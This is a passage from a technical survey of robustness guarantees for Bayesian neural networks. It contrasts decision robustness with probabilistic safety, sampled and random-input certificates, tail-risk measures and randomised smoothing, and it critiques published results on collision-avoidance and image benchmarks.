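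Some errors in a loss don't change the decision, however, such as multiplying the loss by a positive constant or adding an amount that depends only on the correct answer. Elkan criticises a published cost matrix for bank loans that sets the cost of refusing a good customer at 1, approving a bad customer at 5, and refusing a bad customer or approving a good one at 0. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether or not the customer would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost. Setting both at 0 and counting the profit on a good loan as a cost of −1 corrects the matrix. This subtracts 1 from both costs for good customers and changes nothing else, so with either matrix the bank should refuse a loan when the probability of default is above 1/6. The original matrix gives misleading totals, as Elkan shows, but a certificate would be equally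 valid for both matrices because they lead to the same decisions.

Other errors do change the decision, and common practice does little to prevent them. Gneiting cites three surveys, from 1995 to 2007, in which between 44% and 52% of respondents in businesses and organisations evaluated their forecasts by the absolute error as a percentage of the actual value. This loss favours forecasts that are much too low, and for the volatile asset price the best forecast under it is near zero. A proof that such a forecast stays within a narrow band would be of little use to anyone who wanted to know the likely price.

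The usual reply is that any system that gives a single answer already weighs errors against each other, even if nobody writes the weights down. A classifier that returns the most probable class treats all errors as equally bad. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide for the widely used software library scikit-learn, warns that the default threshold of 0.5 is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". Gneiting argues that anyone who requests a single forecast should either announce the loss beforehand or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile. A claim of decision robustness must include this information, because ŷ is undefined without it.

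Stating the loss lets other people check whether it is right. They can compare it with the software in use, since a certificate for the 0-1 loss does not cover a classifier whose operator has lowered the threshold to 1/11. They can also compare it with the safe set. A loss that weights a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm fits poorly with S = {no hazard}, which treats every false alarm as unsafe.

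An engineer who is unsure of the costs can also certify a decision for a range of them. If the hazard probability never exceeds 0.20, the decision is "no hazard" throughout T for every cost of a miss below 4, again with a false alarm at 1. If the probability never falls below 0.05, the decision is "hazard" for every cost above 19. Between 4 and 19, the two bounds are not enough to establish either decision. Publishing the probability bounds is therefore more useful than publishing only "robust" or "not robust", because readers can apply their own costs. Bounds on the mean in regression are less helpful for this purpose, because a mean of 4 is compatible with a median of 0, as in the first example, and also with a median of 4.

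Even the right loss can lead to a poor decision if the posterior is wrong. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026), where "network" means a graph, considers decisions that minimise the worst expected loss over all distributions close to the posterior. This protects against errors in the posterior but keeps the loss fixed.

The prior also affects the worst-case expected loss. In *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Coulson and Wells (2026) study the simple problem of estimating several unknown means from a noisy observation of each, under squared loss. They prove that, with three or more means, a Bayesian network whose prior has a fixed scale does not achieve the lowest possible worst-case expected loss, because the prior gives too little probability to large values and so pulls large estimates too far towards zero. With five or more means, placing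 a suitable distribution on the prior's scale gives a rule that does achieve it.

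## A safe decision compared with a high share of safe networks

Decision robustness depends only on the averaged prediction, so it doesn't show how the individual networks behave. Probabilistic robustness measures how many of them are safe. It is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior maps every input in T into S:

P_safe(T, S) = Prob_w( f_w(x) ∈ S for all x ∈ T )

Here f_w is the network with weights w. For a classifier, we take its output to be the list of class probabilities.

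*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) defines this quantity and calls it "probabilistic safety". In the paper's first example, a Bayesian network learns the curve y = x³ from 50 noisy points. The input region T is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, and the safe set S is the interval from −5 to 5. Each setting of the weights gives one curve, and P_safe is the probability that a randomly drawn curve stays between −5 and 5 over all of T.

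A high P_safe does not guarantee a safe decision, and a safe decision does not guarantee a high P_safe.

### The posterior mass of safe weights

Every possible setting of the weights belongs to one of two sets. H contains the settings whose network is safe for every input in T, and K contains all the others. If P(H) is the posterior probability of H, then

P_safe(T, S) = P(H) = 1 − P(K)

For a posterior made of sampled networks, P(H) is the share of those networks that pass. For a Gaussian posterior, it is an integral over the space of weights.

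A network that is wrong at one input in T counts as unsafe, just like a network that is wrong everywhere. The size of the error doesn't matter either. If S = [−1, 1], an output of 1.01 and an output of 1,000 both count as failures, although they affect the mean very differently.

Nobody can compute P_safe exactly for a realistic network. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) point out in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that deciding whether even one given network is safe throughout T is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does this efficiently in every case. Verifiers therefore look for boxes of weight settings that they can prove safe or unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on P_safe, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound.

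P_safe can take any value from 0 to 1, so a yes-or-no claim needs a threshold. Wicker and colleagues require 0.98 in a test on aircraft and 0.7 in tests on concrete and power plants. The definition of P_safe provides no basis for choosing between these thresholds.

### Safe decisions from unsafe networks

Suppose the posterior consists of two equally probable networks. One outputs +2 for every input in T, and the other outputs −2. The safe set is S = [−1, 1]. Under squared loss, the decision is the mean of the two outputs, which is 0. This is in S, so the model has decision robustness. But neither network gives a safe output, so P_safe = 0.

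In this example the errors cancel at every input. In classification, a model can also be safe because its networks make their errors at different inputs. Suppose there are 100 equally probable networks, and we divide T into 100 parts, one for each network. Each network misclassifies some images in its own part and gives the right class a probability of at least 0.9 in the other 99. For any image, at least 99 networks give the right class a probability of at least 0.9, so the average is at least 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. The model's decision is therefore right throughout T, but every network misclassifies some images in T, so P_safe is again 0.

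If we pick one image and then draw a network, the network is right with a probability of at least 0.99. P_safe is much lower because it requires the same network to be right for every image. Wicker and colleagues stated the general relation in 2020:

P_safe(T, S) ≤ min over x ∈ T of Prob_w( f_w(x) ∈ S )

In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0.99.

A bound on the averaged probability does tell us something about the right side. Suppose there are two classes, and the averaged probability of the right class is at least 0.8 for every x in T. Let q be the share of networks that classify x correctly. Each of those networks gives the right class a probability of at most 1, and each of the others gives it at most 0.5, so

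0.8 ≤ q + 0.5(1 − q)

This means q is at least 0.6. For each image, at least 60% of the networks are right. But it may be a different 60% for each image, so P_safe could still be 0.

### Unsafe decisions from mostly safe networks

Suppose that 99% of the networks output 0 for every input, the other 1% output 1,000, and S = [−1, 1]. P_safe is 0.99, but the decision under squared loss is the mean output, 10, which is unsafe. If the rare output were 1,000,000, the mean would be 10,000 and P_safe would still be 0.99.

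Under absolute loss, the same networks lead to a safe decision, because their median output is 0. More generally, if S is an interval and P_safe is above one half, the median output is always in S: at every input, more than half of the outputs are at or above the lower end of S, and more than half are at or below the upper end. For the α-quantile, P_safe must exceed both α and 1 − α. (Measurement noise can still move the median or quantile of y itself out of S.)

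A class probability can't exceed 1, so a classifier has no outliers of this size. Even so, a confident minority can outweigh a hesitant majority. Suppose the image shows a stop sign:

| | Share of networks | Stop | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant networks | 60% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Confident networks | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.306 | 0.694 |

If the networks behave this way throughout T, P_safe is 0.6, but the decision is "speed limit". A vote among the networks would choose "stop", because each network would count equally regardless of confidence. But voting is a different decision rule, and it does not minimise expected loss under the averaged probabilities.

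A higher threshold for P_safe does not remove the problem. If 99% of the networks give "stop" a probability of 0.503 and the rest give it 0, the average is 0.498, and the decision is still wrong. A margin in the safe networks' probabilities does help. If every safe network gives the right class a probability of at least p throughout T, the average is at least p × P_safe. With p = 0.9, the decision is right if P_safe exceeds 0.5/0.9, or about 56%.

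The 2020 paper contains a general form of this bound. If S requires output i to be greater than some positive number a, then

a × P_safe(T, S) ≤ min over x ∈ T of E[ f_w,i(x) ]

where f_w,i is the network's i-th output. For the stop sign, a is 0.5 and P_safe is 0.6, so the bound is 0.3, just below the actual average of 0.306. With a = 0.5 the bound can never exceed 0.5, which is why a majority of barely correct networks proves so little.

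The inequality is valid only if the outputs are never negative, a condition that Wicker and colleagues do not state. If 90% of the networks output 2, the rest output −100, and a is 1, the left side is 0.9 and the mean is −8.2. Class probabilities are never negative, but regression outputs can be.

### When the share of safe networks is enough

If P_safe = 1 and S is a convex polytope, the averaged output lies in S for every input in T. To prove this, take any x in T and any one of the inequalities that define S, say c·y + d ≥ 0. With probability 1, a network drawn from the posterior satisfies it, so the quantity c·f_w(x) + d is never negative and its average can't be negative either. Because averaging is linear, that average equals

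c·E[f_w(x)] + d

so the averaged output satisfies the inequality too. The same reasoning works for every inequality and every x. It covers decisions under squared loss, and it covers decisions under the 0-1 loss when S is the set in which the right class has the highest probability.

The proof fails if S is not convex. In the earlier steering example, suppose half the networks choose the left turn and half the right. With the two-part safe set, every network is safe, but the mean points straight at the obstacle. Classifiers can fail in the same way. In the road-sign example, network A chooses "speed limit" and network B chooses "stop". If only those two labels are acceptable, P_safe = 1, but the averaged probabilities lead to "construction".

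P_safe is rarely exactly 1. A Gaussian posterior gives some probability to every region of the weight space, including regions where the networks are unsafe. P_safe can be 1 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which represents the posterior as a finite set of networks, all of which may pass.

If P_safe is below 1, one also needs a limit on what the unsafe networks can output. Suppose every network's output is a single number between a and b, S = [l, u] lies within that range, and P_safe is at least η. Then for every x in T,

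ηl + (1 − η)a ≤ E[f_w(x)] ≤ ηu + (1 − η)b

The safe networks output at least l and the others at least a, so the mean is at least l × P_safe + a × (1 − P_safe). Since l is no smaller than a, this expression is lowest when P_safe equals η. The upper bound follows in the same way.

For the concrete model, suppose all outputs lie between 0 and 100 megapascals and S = [35, 45]. With η = 0.98, the mean must be between 34.3 and 46.1, a range slightly wider than S. With η = 0.7, the mean could be anywhere from 24.5 to 61.5, so a threshold of 0.7 constrains the decision only loosely.

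An engineer who wants to prove that the mean stays within [35, 45] can certify the networks for a narrower band. If at least 98% of them stay between 35.8 and 43.8 throughout T, the mean stays between 35.08 and 44.92. This requires the limits of 0 and 100 to hold, for instance because the software clips each network's output before averaging. Without such limits, no value of η below 1 guarantees a bound on the mean.

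### Averaging many networks or acting on one

The relevant property depends on how the system uses the posterior. If the system averages the networks' predictions for each input and acts on the result, it is decision robustness. If the system draws one network and uses it for every input, perhaps because running many is too slow, it is P_safe, the probability that the drawn network is safe throughout T.

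Whether a system averages its networks' outputs or uses a single network can change whether its decision is safe. With the outputs +2 and −2, the averaging system is always safe and the single-network system never is. With the outputs 0 and 1,000, the averaging system is always unsafe, while a single network has a 99% chance of being safe.

Once an engineer has drawn a network, an ordinary verifier can check it. P_safe is therefore most useful before the draw, or when many devices each draw their own network. If 1,000 cars each draw one and P_safe is 0.98, about 20 of them will have a network that fails somewhere in T.

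Some systems draw a new network for each input. The relevant probability is then that of a safe output at that input, which can be much higher than P_safe. In the example with 100 networks, each image has at most a 1% chance of causing an error, though the chance of at least one error over 100 images can still reach 63%. Drawing a new network each time does prevent an attacker from reusing one image that always causes an error, which is possible with a fixed network.

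A certificate for the full posterior average does not cover a system that averages only a few sampled networks. If a system draws ten networks from the posterior with outputs +2 and −2, their mean falls outside [−1, 1] whenever at least eight of the ten have the same output, which happens 11% of the time. One remedy is to draw the ten networks once, keep them, and treat them as the posterior, so that the certificate applies to the software as it runs.

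In an appendix, Wicker and colleagues recommend using decision bounds to show that a prediction is correct and P_safe to assess epistemic uncertainty. This is uncertainty caused by a lack of training data, and it shows up as disagreement among the networks. They argue that if no class has a high P_safe, the networks do not all predict the same class, so the model's prediction is uncertain.

That argument works when T is a single input, but in a larger region P_safe can be low even when the networks agree. Suppose all the networks are identical and switch from one class to another somewhere in T. They agree on every image, but none of them assigns a single class to the whole region, so P_safe is 0 for every class.

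In the version published in 2024, Wicker and colleagues use P_safe for handwritten digits but decision bounds for chest X-rays, because diagnosing pneumonia is safety-critical. A better reason would be that the clinic acts on the averaged prediction. If it acted on one sampled network's prediction, P_safe would be the right measure no matter how high the stakes.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance study

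Wicker and colleagues apply both properties to the collision-avoidance benchmark in their preprint. The system consists of 40 Bayesian networks, one for each of 40 parts of the training data, and each has a single hidden layer of 125 units.

For P_safe, they checked each of the 1.8 million input boxes, with S as the set of outputs that rank the correct advice highest. A box counts as safe if the lower bound on P_safe is above 0.98, and as unsafe if the upper bound is below 0.05. The computation took 61 hours and produced these counts:

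| Correct advice | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 620,158 | 168,431 | 7,313 | 795,902 |
| Weak left | 257,453 | 34,379 | 32,639 | 324,471 |
| Weak right | 257,724 | 36,839 | 28,612 | 323,175 |
| Strong left | 101,346 | 64,618 | 23,799 | 189,763 |
| Strong right | 104,546 | 70,310 | 15,135 | 189,991 |
| All | 1,341,227 | 374,577 | 107,498 | 1,823,302 |

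The sums in the last column differ from some of the totals in the preprint. For "strong left" the preprint gives 178,853, which is 10,910 less than the sum of the three counts. The percentages in that row match the larger number, so the printed total is probably wrong. The totals for "clear of conflict" and "weak left" are off by 49 and 28. The preprint reports 74.0% of the boxes as safe and 20.6% as unsafe, but with the corrected total the shares are 73.6% and 20.5%. The published version can't be used to check the totals because it omits the table and reports average bounds for 1,000 test examples instead.

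The strong turns, which presumably matter most in an emergency, have the worst results. Only 53.4% of the "strong left" boxes and 55.0% of the "strong right" boxes count as safe. Wicker and colleagues suggest that the cause is a shortage of training examples for these turns.

A box is "unsafe" if at least 95% of the networks each give wrong advice for some input in it. The averaged decision could still be right throughout the box, because the networks may fail at different inputs.

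Wicker and colleagues compare these results with the system's 92% accuracy and conclude that roughly 18% of its decisions are correct but not robust. That figure is 92% minus 74%, so it counts the undecided boxes as not robust. If the system is also 92% accurate on these boxes, and we count only the 20.5% labelled unsafe, the share is at least 12.5%, because wrong decisions can account for at most 8%.

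For decision robustness, the study used larger regions with gaps between them and bounded the averaged probability of the correct advice. With variational inference, the upper and lower bounds were 0.08 apart on average, and at most about 0.16. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the average gap was 0.11, but for a few inputs it reached as much as 0.72, which gives almost no information about the decision. The lower bounds were nevertheless higher on average for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The study does not report in how many regions the decision was provably right, and the regions differ from those used for P_safe, so the results can't show how often one property holds without the other in practice.

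The stated settings raise a more serious doubt than the errors in the table. According to the preprint, the verifier examined five boxes of weights, each extending 2.5 standard deviations to either side of a sampled setting. A Gaussian weight lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean with a probability of 0.9876. Each network has more than 1,000 weights, and the variational posterior treats them as independent. Even a box centred on the mean therefore contains at most

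0.9876^1000 ≈ 0.000004

of the posterior. Five such boxes contain at most 0.00002, which is far too little to prove that P_safe is above 0.98 or below 0.05.

The same problem affects the average gap of 0.08 for variational inference. The bounds should be almost 1 apart, because they must allow for the worst possible outputs from all networks outside the boxes. The method as described can't have produced these figures with these settings, so they should not count as proven. The calculation also gives reason to doubt the traffic-sign results from the same preprint, where three boxes of 3 standard deviations had to cover a network with 471,000 parameters. The calculation does not apply to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, where the posterior is a finite set of networks.

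### Better lower bounds on P_safe

A programming error may explain the discrepancy. Batten and colleagues found one in the code for the 2020 paper, and it made the paper's values of P_safe far too high. Suppose a network has two weights, and the verifier has proved two boxes safe. Each box covers 40% of the probability for each weight, and the boxes don't overlap in either weight. Each box then has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the total is 0.32. The code instead added the two boxes' probabilities for each weight, which gives 0.8, and then multiplied 0.8 by 0.8 to get 0.64. This includes networks that take one weight from each box, which the verifier never checked. With thousands of weights, the overestimate can be enormous. Batten and colleagues examined only the 2020 code, so it is unclear whether the same error affected the aircraft study.

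Their own methods address a weakness in the approach, which is that all the boxes have the same size relative to the spread of the weights. Small boxes contain almost none of the posterior. In a network with 1,000 parameters, for example, a box that extends 3 standard deviations in each direction contains less than 8% of it, even when centred on the mean. Adding more boxes hardly helps, because the number required grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Larger boxes, however, are more likely to include an unsafe network or to make the bounds too loose for a proof.

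Pure Iterative Expansion lets the box size vary. It starts with a small box around a sampled setting and checks whether all the networks in the box are safe throughout T. If they are, it enlarges the box and checks again, until a check fails. It then keeps the last box that passed and moves on to another sample.

Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion also changes the shape of the box. For each weight, it calculates whether a small increase would move the output towards or away from the edge of S. It then stretches the box further in the directions that appear harmless. These calculations only guide the search, and the box must still pass the same safety check.

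Batten and colleagues prove that, for the same samples and starting size, pure expansion never gives a worse lower bound than fixed boxes. They say the same of the gradient-guided method, but the proof doesn't carry over directly, because that method's first box is already larger than the fixed one and can fail a check that the fixed box would pass.

In their experiments, every method could make the same number of safety checks per image. The results below are mean lower bounds on P_safe, in per cent, for some of the nine networks:

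| Network | Radius | Fixed boxes | Pure expansion | Gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, one layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST, two layers of 256 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| MNIST, two layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, two layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

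The bounds more than doubled for the three networks with one hidden layer, but improved much less for the others. For the largest MNIST network, none of the methods proved anything. In the CIFAR-10 test, only the last three layers are Bayesian, and the radius is 0, so T contains only the unaltered image. Even so, the best mean bound is 35.6%. The shape of the box can greatly affect the bound for an individual image. Stretching the box raised the bound for one CIFAR-10 image from 36.5% to 97.8%.

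Many networks can be safe even when the bound is low. Batten and colleagues also drew 50 networks from each posterior and tested each one. For most of the models, the share that passed was higher than the best proven bound.

Six of the MNIST models came from the 2020 paper and have narrow posteriors, with standard deviations of about 0.00001. For one of them, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%. When the posterior is this narrow, the networks are nearly the same, so their average behaves much like any one of them, and the two properties usually either both hold or both fail. The difference matters more for broad posteriors, whose networks produce more varied outputs.

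The training method also has a large effect on the bounds that can be proved for P_safe. Wicker and colleagues compare ordinary training on MNIST with robust training, which accounts for worst-case changes to the images. They could prove only low values of P_safe after ordinary training, even at a radius of 0.001, but obtained useful bounds at a radius of 0.1 after robust training.

Other researchers work from samples of the posterior, so they can't be certain about all of it. For example, in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues use samples to estimate the set of possible outputs and add a risk measure that can give more weight to bad outcomes.

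Some recent work uses "probabilistic robustness" in a different sense. *BaB-prob* (2025) adds random noise to the input of one fixed network and checks whether the network keeps the right answer with probability at least 0.95. P_safe is the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe for every input in T, including inputs that random noise would almost never produce. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also studies ordinary deep networks, and searches for regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

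## Guarantees for random inputs and guarantees from random samples

P_safe is a probability over the weights. Probability can enter a guarantee in two other places. If the inputs are random, the guarantee covers most inputs drawn from a distribution instead of every input in T. If the verifier works from random samples, the certificate is correct only with confidence 1 − δ.

### Random inputs and rare failures

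A random-input guarantee about the decision has the form

Prob_x( ŷ(x) ∈ S ) ≥ η

Here x follows a chosen distribution and η is a threshold such as 0.9999.

Suppose we draw images uniformly from the ball around a traffic sign with 2,352 colour values, and the model fails only if twenty particular values all lie in the upper half of their ranges. A random image meets this condition with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so the decision is safe with probability 0.999999 and the model passes a test that requires 99.99%. It still lacks decision robustness, and an attacker who knows the weakness can make it fail by slightly raising those twenty values.

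The guarantee that matters depends on what changes the input. With sensor noise, the probability of failure determines how often the system fails. A camera that takes 30 images per second, with fresh noise in each, would produce the one-in-a-million failure about once every nine hours, whereas a 99.99% guarantee would allow a failure about every five and a half minutes. With an adversary, the probability is irrelevant because the adversary chooses the input.

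Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, doubt that assuming a distribution over inputs suits safety-critical uses, because adversarial examples often fill a negligible part of the input space. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, object instead to worst-case verifiers, which fail a whole region for a single bad input, whether the failure is an isolated point or covers a large part of the region. Cardelli's objection is valid for attacks and Marzari's for noise.

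Decision robustness does not always imply the random-input guarantee either. It does if the distribution produces only inputs in T, but Gaussian noise has no upper limit. Suppose the noise on each of the 2,352 values has a standard deviation of ε/3. One value stays within ε with a probability of 0.9973, but all of them do so with a probability of only

0.9973^2352 ≈ 0.0017

More than 99.8% of the noisy images fall outside T, where the certificate does not apply. For T to contain 99.99% of them, ε would have to be about 5.5 standard deviations.

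### Two recent verifiers for random inputs

The verifier in *BaB-prob* works on networks of ReLU units, which output z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. It starts with two linear functions of the input, one that bounds the network's score from below and one that bounds it from above. A positive score means a correct answer, so the probability that the lower function is positive is a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer, and the upper function likewise gives an upper bound. If the threshold lies between these bounds, the verifier picks a unit and treats z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases. The unit is linear in each case, which makes the bounds tighter. The verifier adds the bounds across cases and stops when the total lower bound reaches the threshold or the total upper bound falls below it.

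The better of the new verifier's two versions settled 57% of the questions about an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, given 120 seconds per question and a threshold of 0.95. An older method, PROVEN, settled 7%. The advantage disappears for networks with very few inputs. On a benchmark with five inputs, the new verifier settled 48% of the questions, while a competing method that divides the input space settled 92%.

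In theory this method is sound and complete for ReLU networks. In practice, the software estimates the probability of each case by random sampling, because the exact calculation takes too long. Its answers therefore involve both kinds of probability: the network is right for at least 95% of the noisy inputs, and the confidence in this claim exceeds 99.99% for nearly all questions.

The method in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* divides the input space into boxes. It first runs the network on random inputs to find roughly where outputs change from safe to unsafe, and places the edges of the boxes near that boundary. Bound propagation then proves a box safe, proves it unsafe or leaves it undecided, and the method divides the most probable undecided box again. As with the boxes of weights for P_safe, the total probability of the safe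 boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound.

The main test used nine networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For one of them, the method took 47 seconds to place the probability of safe advice between 0.985 and 1.000. An earlier tool, ProbStar, took 316 seconds and gave a wider range, 0.934 to 0.997. Across the nine networks, between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability remained undecided, so the method could not show that any of them gives safe advice with 99.99% probability. The method also stops dividing boxes with a probability below 0.00001, so a one-in-a-million failure could lie inside one of them. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the undecided share ranged from 8% to 65%.

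### Confidence in a sampled certificate

Cardelli and colleagues sampled networks instead of inputs. In 2019 there was no method for proving bounds on a whole posterior, but verifiers for single networks already existed. The procedure draws a network from the posterior, checks whether any input in T changes its prediction, and repeats. The share of networks that pass is an estimate p̂ of the true share p, and the procedure continues until

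Prob( |p̂ − p| > θ ) ≤ γ

A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, gives a sufficient number of networks:

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

Cardelli and colleagues set both θ and γ to 0.075, which requires 292 networks. A refinement reduces this number when nearly all the networks pass or nearly all fail. For example, 181 networks are enough once the results show that p is above 0.9.

A γ of 0.075 corresponds to a confidence of 92.5%. If someone repeated the whole procedure many times, at most 7.5% of the runs would be off by more than θ. The result of a single run doesn't show whether it is one of them.

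Reducing the error bound θ requires many more networks than raising the confidence. Suppose a tester has 1,000 images and wants 92.5% confidence that all the estimates are within θ at once. Dividing γ by 1,000 achieves this and raises the number of networks per image only from 292 to 906. Dividing θ by ten instead raises it from 292 to about 29,200.

The result is a share of networks, like P_safe, and Cardelli and colleagues note that their measures do not involve any decision procedure. The study is also limited because much of it used attacks instead of proofs. The verifier could handle only a small patch of each digit image, so the researchers attacked each sampled network to test whole images and traffic signs. An attack can miss a weakness, and sampling more networks does not correct that error.

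Sampling the inputs has a similar limitation. If n random inputs all lead to safe decisions, then at least a share R of the inputs is safe, with confidence

1 − Rⁿ

For R = 0.9999 and a confidence of 99%, n is 46,050. The model with the twenty-value weakness would pass this test with about 95.5% probability, and its certificate would be true, because more than 99.99% of inputs are safe. Extending the claim to 99.9999% takes 4.6 million inputs, and no number of random inputs can extend it to all of T.

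Marzari and colleagues use sampling inside a worst-case verifier. Ordinary bound propagation calculates a range for each unit that is sure to contain the true range but may be too wide. In one small example, the exact output range is −33 to 18.9, and a standard method returns −42 to 24.3. Their method runs random inputs through the network and records the lowest and highest value at each unit. This range can be narrower than the true one but never wider, so an error could lead the verifier to certify an unsafe region. The narrower ranges allow certified radii up to 3.62 times those of worst-case methods, with a stated confidence of at least 99%.

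The basic guarantee covers only a share R of random inputs, although further theorems limit how far the true minimum can lie below the sampled one. The printed sample size of 46,050 is also large enough to bound only one end of a range. If the same samples are used to bound both the lowest and highest values, the confidence is about 94% at R = 0.9999, and reaching 99% requires about 66,400 samples.

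### The objection from tail risk

Zhang and colleagues object that a guarantee about an expectation can hide rare but severe errors. Their method, RAC-BNN, draws inputs and networks at random and scores each outcome by subtracting the probability of the right class from the highest probability of any wrong class. The score is −1 for a confident correct answer and +1 for a confident error. The method then estimates the average of the worst α share of the scores, which is called conditional value at risk in finance. With α = 1 this is the mean of all the scores, and with α = 0.25 it is the average of the worst quarter. The estimate lies within a chosen margin of the true value with confidence 1 − β.

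For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the mean score under pixel noise was −0.191. The worst half averaged +0.443 and the worst quarter +0.885, all within a margin of 0.1. In the worst quarter of cases the network is typically wrong and confident, though a reader who saw only the mean would think it was usually right. A network for handwritten digits scored −0.999 even in its worst quarter.

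This is a good reason not to judge a model by its mean score, but a weaker argument against decision robustness. Decision robustness averages over the networks but not over the inputs, so one wrong decision anywhere in T makes the property false. A defender can also reply that an individual network's error does no harm unless it changes the average the system acts on, and that the loss should penalize severe errors heavily, which then shifts the decision.

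RAC-BNN's score and decision robustness can disagree in either direction, as two examples with two classes show. Suppose that at every input, 70% of the networks are certain of the right class and 30% are certain of the wrong one. The worst quarter of the scores averages +1, but the networks' average probability for the right class is 0.7 everywhere, so every decision is right. Now suppose all the networks are certain and agree, but are wrong on 1% of the inputs. The worst quarter averages −0.92, which looks very safe, but decision robustness fails. Because RAC-BNN pools inputs and networks, a few bad inputs can produce the same score as a few bad networks.

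The defender's reply has a limit, because a certificate for the mean does not reveal disagreement among the networks. Suppose 95% of them predict a concrete strength of 42 megapascals and 5% predict 10. Under squared loss the decision is 40.4, which is inside S = [35, 45], but if the minority is right, the concrete is dangerously weak. A tail measure would reveal this disagreement. The defender could answer that squared loss was the wrong choice, because under the quantile loss with α = 0.04 the decision is 10 and certification fails, but that answer works only if the engineer thought of the risk beforehand.

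Sampling also limits how rare an error RAC-BNN can detect. For MNIST, with a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it needs 2,520 samples for the mean and 38,844 for the worst quarter. Halving the tail fraction α roughly quadruples the number of samples, so the worst one-millionth would take more than two quadrillion.

Zhang and colleagues also report a range on MNIST that is 0.2 wide and takes about one second to compute, compared with 1.572 and 25 seconds for the method of Adams and colleagues. The two ranges bound different quantities, so this comparison does not show that sampling gives a better bound. The wider range covers the expected output at every input in the region, while the narrower one is a confidence interval for an average over random inputs.

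### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random noise to get a guarantee for every input within a radius, but it changes the predictor to do so. As in the work of Xin and colleagues, the smoothed classifier returns the original classifier's most frequent answer over many copies of an image, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

Suppose there are two classes, and the original classifier is right on a share p of the noisy copies of x. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, p falls furthest if the border between the classes is flat and at right angles to the move. The problem then has only one dimension. The border lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the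 move, the share of correct answers is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

This stays above one half, and the smoothed classifier stays right, as long as

r < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.32. With p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but the added noise usually makes the classifier less accurate, which lowers p.

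The radius is a Euclidean distance, so the region is a ball instead of a box. For an image with 2,352 values between 0 and 1, the largest box that fits inside a ball of radius 0.32 has a radius of about 1.7/255. That is slightly less than the 2/255 that Wicker and colleagues use for traffic signs.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the certificate uses a lower bound estimated from samples. If the classifier labels all of 1,000 noisy copies correctly, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.25 is 0.62. With 100,000 copies, all classified correctly, the radius is 0.95.

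Like decision robustness, this guarantee concerns a decision and covers every input in a region. But it applies to the smoothed classifier's decision, and the original classifier may be wrong at x itself. A Bayesian network averages over weights and a smoothed classifier averages over noisy inputs, so a certificate for one does not apply to the other. An engineer can combine them by drawing a new network for each noisy copy of the input, but the certificate then covers only a system that also draws networks this way in operation.

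### Smoothing predictions with several modes

For numerical predictions, smoothing usually returns the mean of the outputs, which fails in the same way as averaging a left turn and a right turn. A common improvement is to sort the outputs and discard a share α at each end before averaging. This removes outliers, but the result can still be far from anything the model predicted. For example, if 40% of the outputs are −3 and 60% are +3, the plain mean is 0.6. Discarding 20% at each end leaves twice as many values of +3 as of −3, so the mean becomes 1.

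In an August 2026 paper, Figueiredo and colleagues sort the noisy outputs into clusters and take a trimmed average within each. The smoothed predictor then picks one of these averages at random, each with probability equal to its cluster's share of the outputs. The certificate gives a box for each chosen cluster and a lower bound on the probability that the prediction lands in one of the boxes. The bound holds for every input within a radius r, with confidence 1 − β.

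The boxes enclose most of the model's outputs, so the certificate covers stability, and someone still has to check that the boxes lie inside S. The proof also requires the same division into clusters for every input within the radius, but the algorithm builds its division around the unperturbed input. A system under attack receives only the perturbed input, so it needs a division fixed in advance. The bound also tends to weaken as the number of clusters grows.

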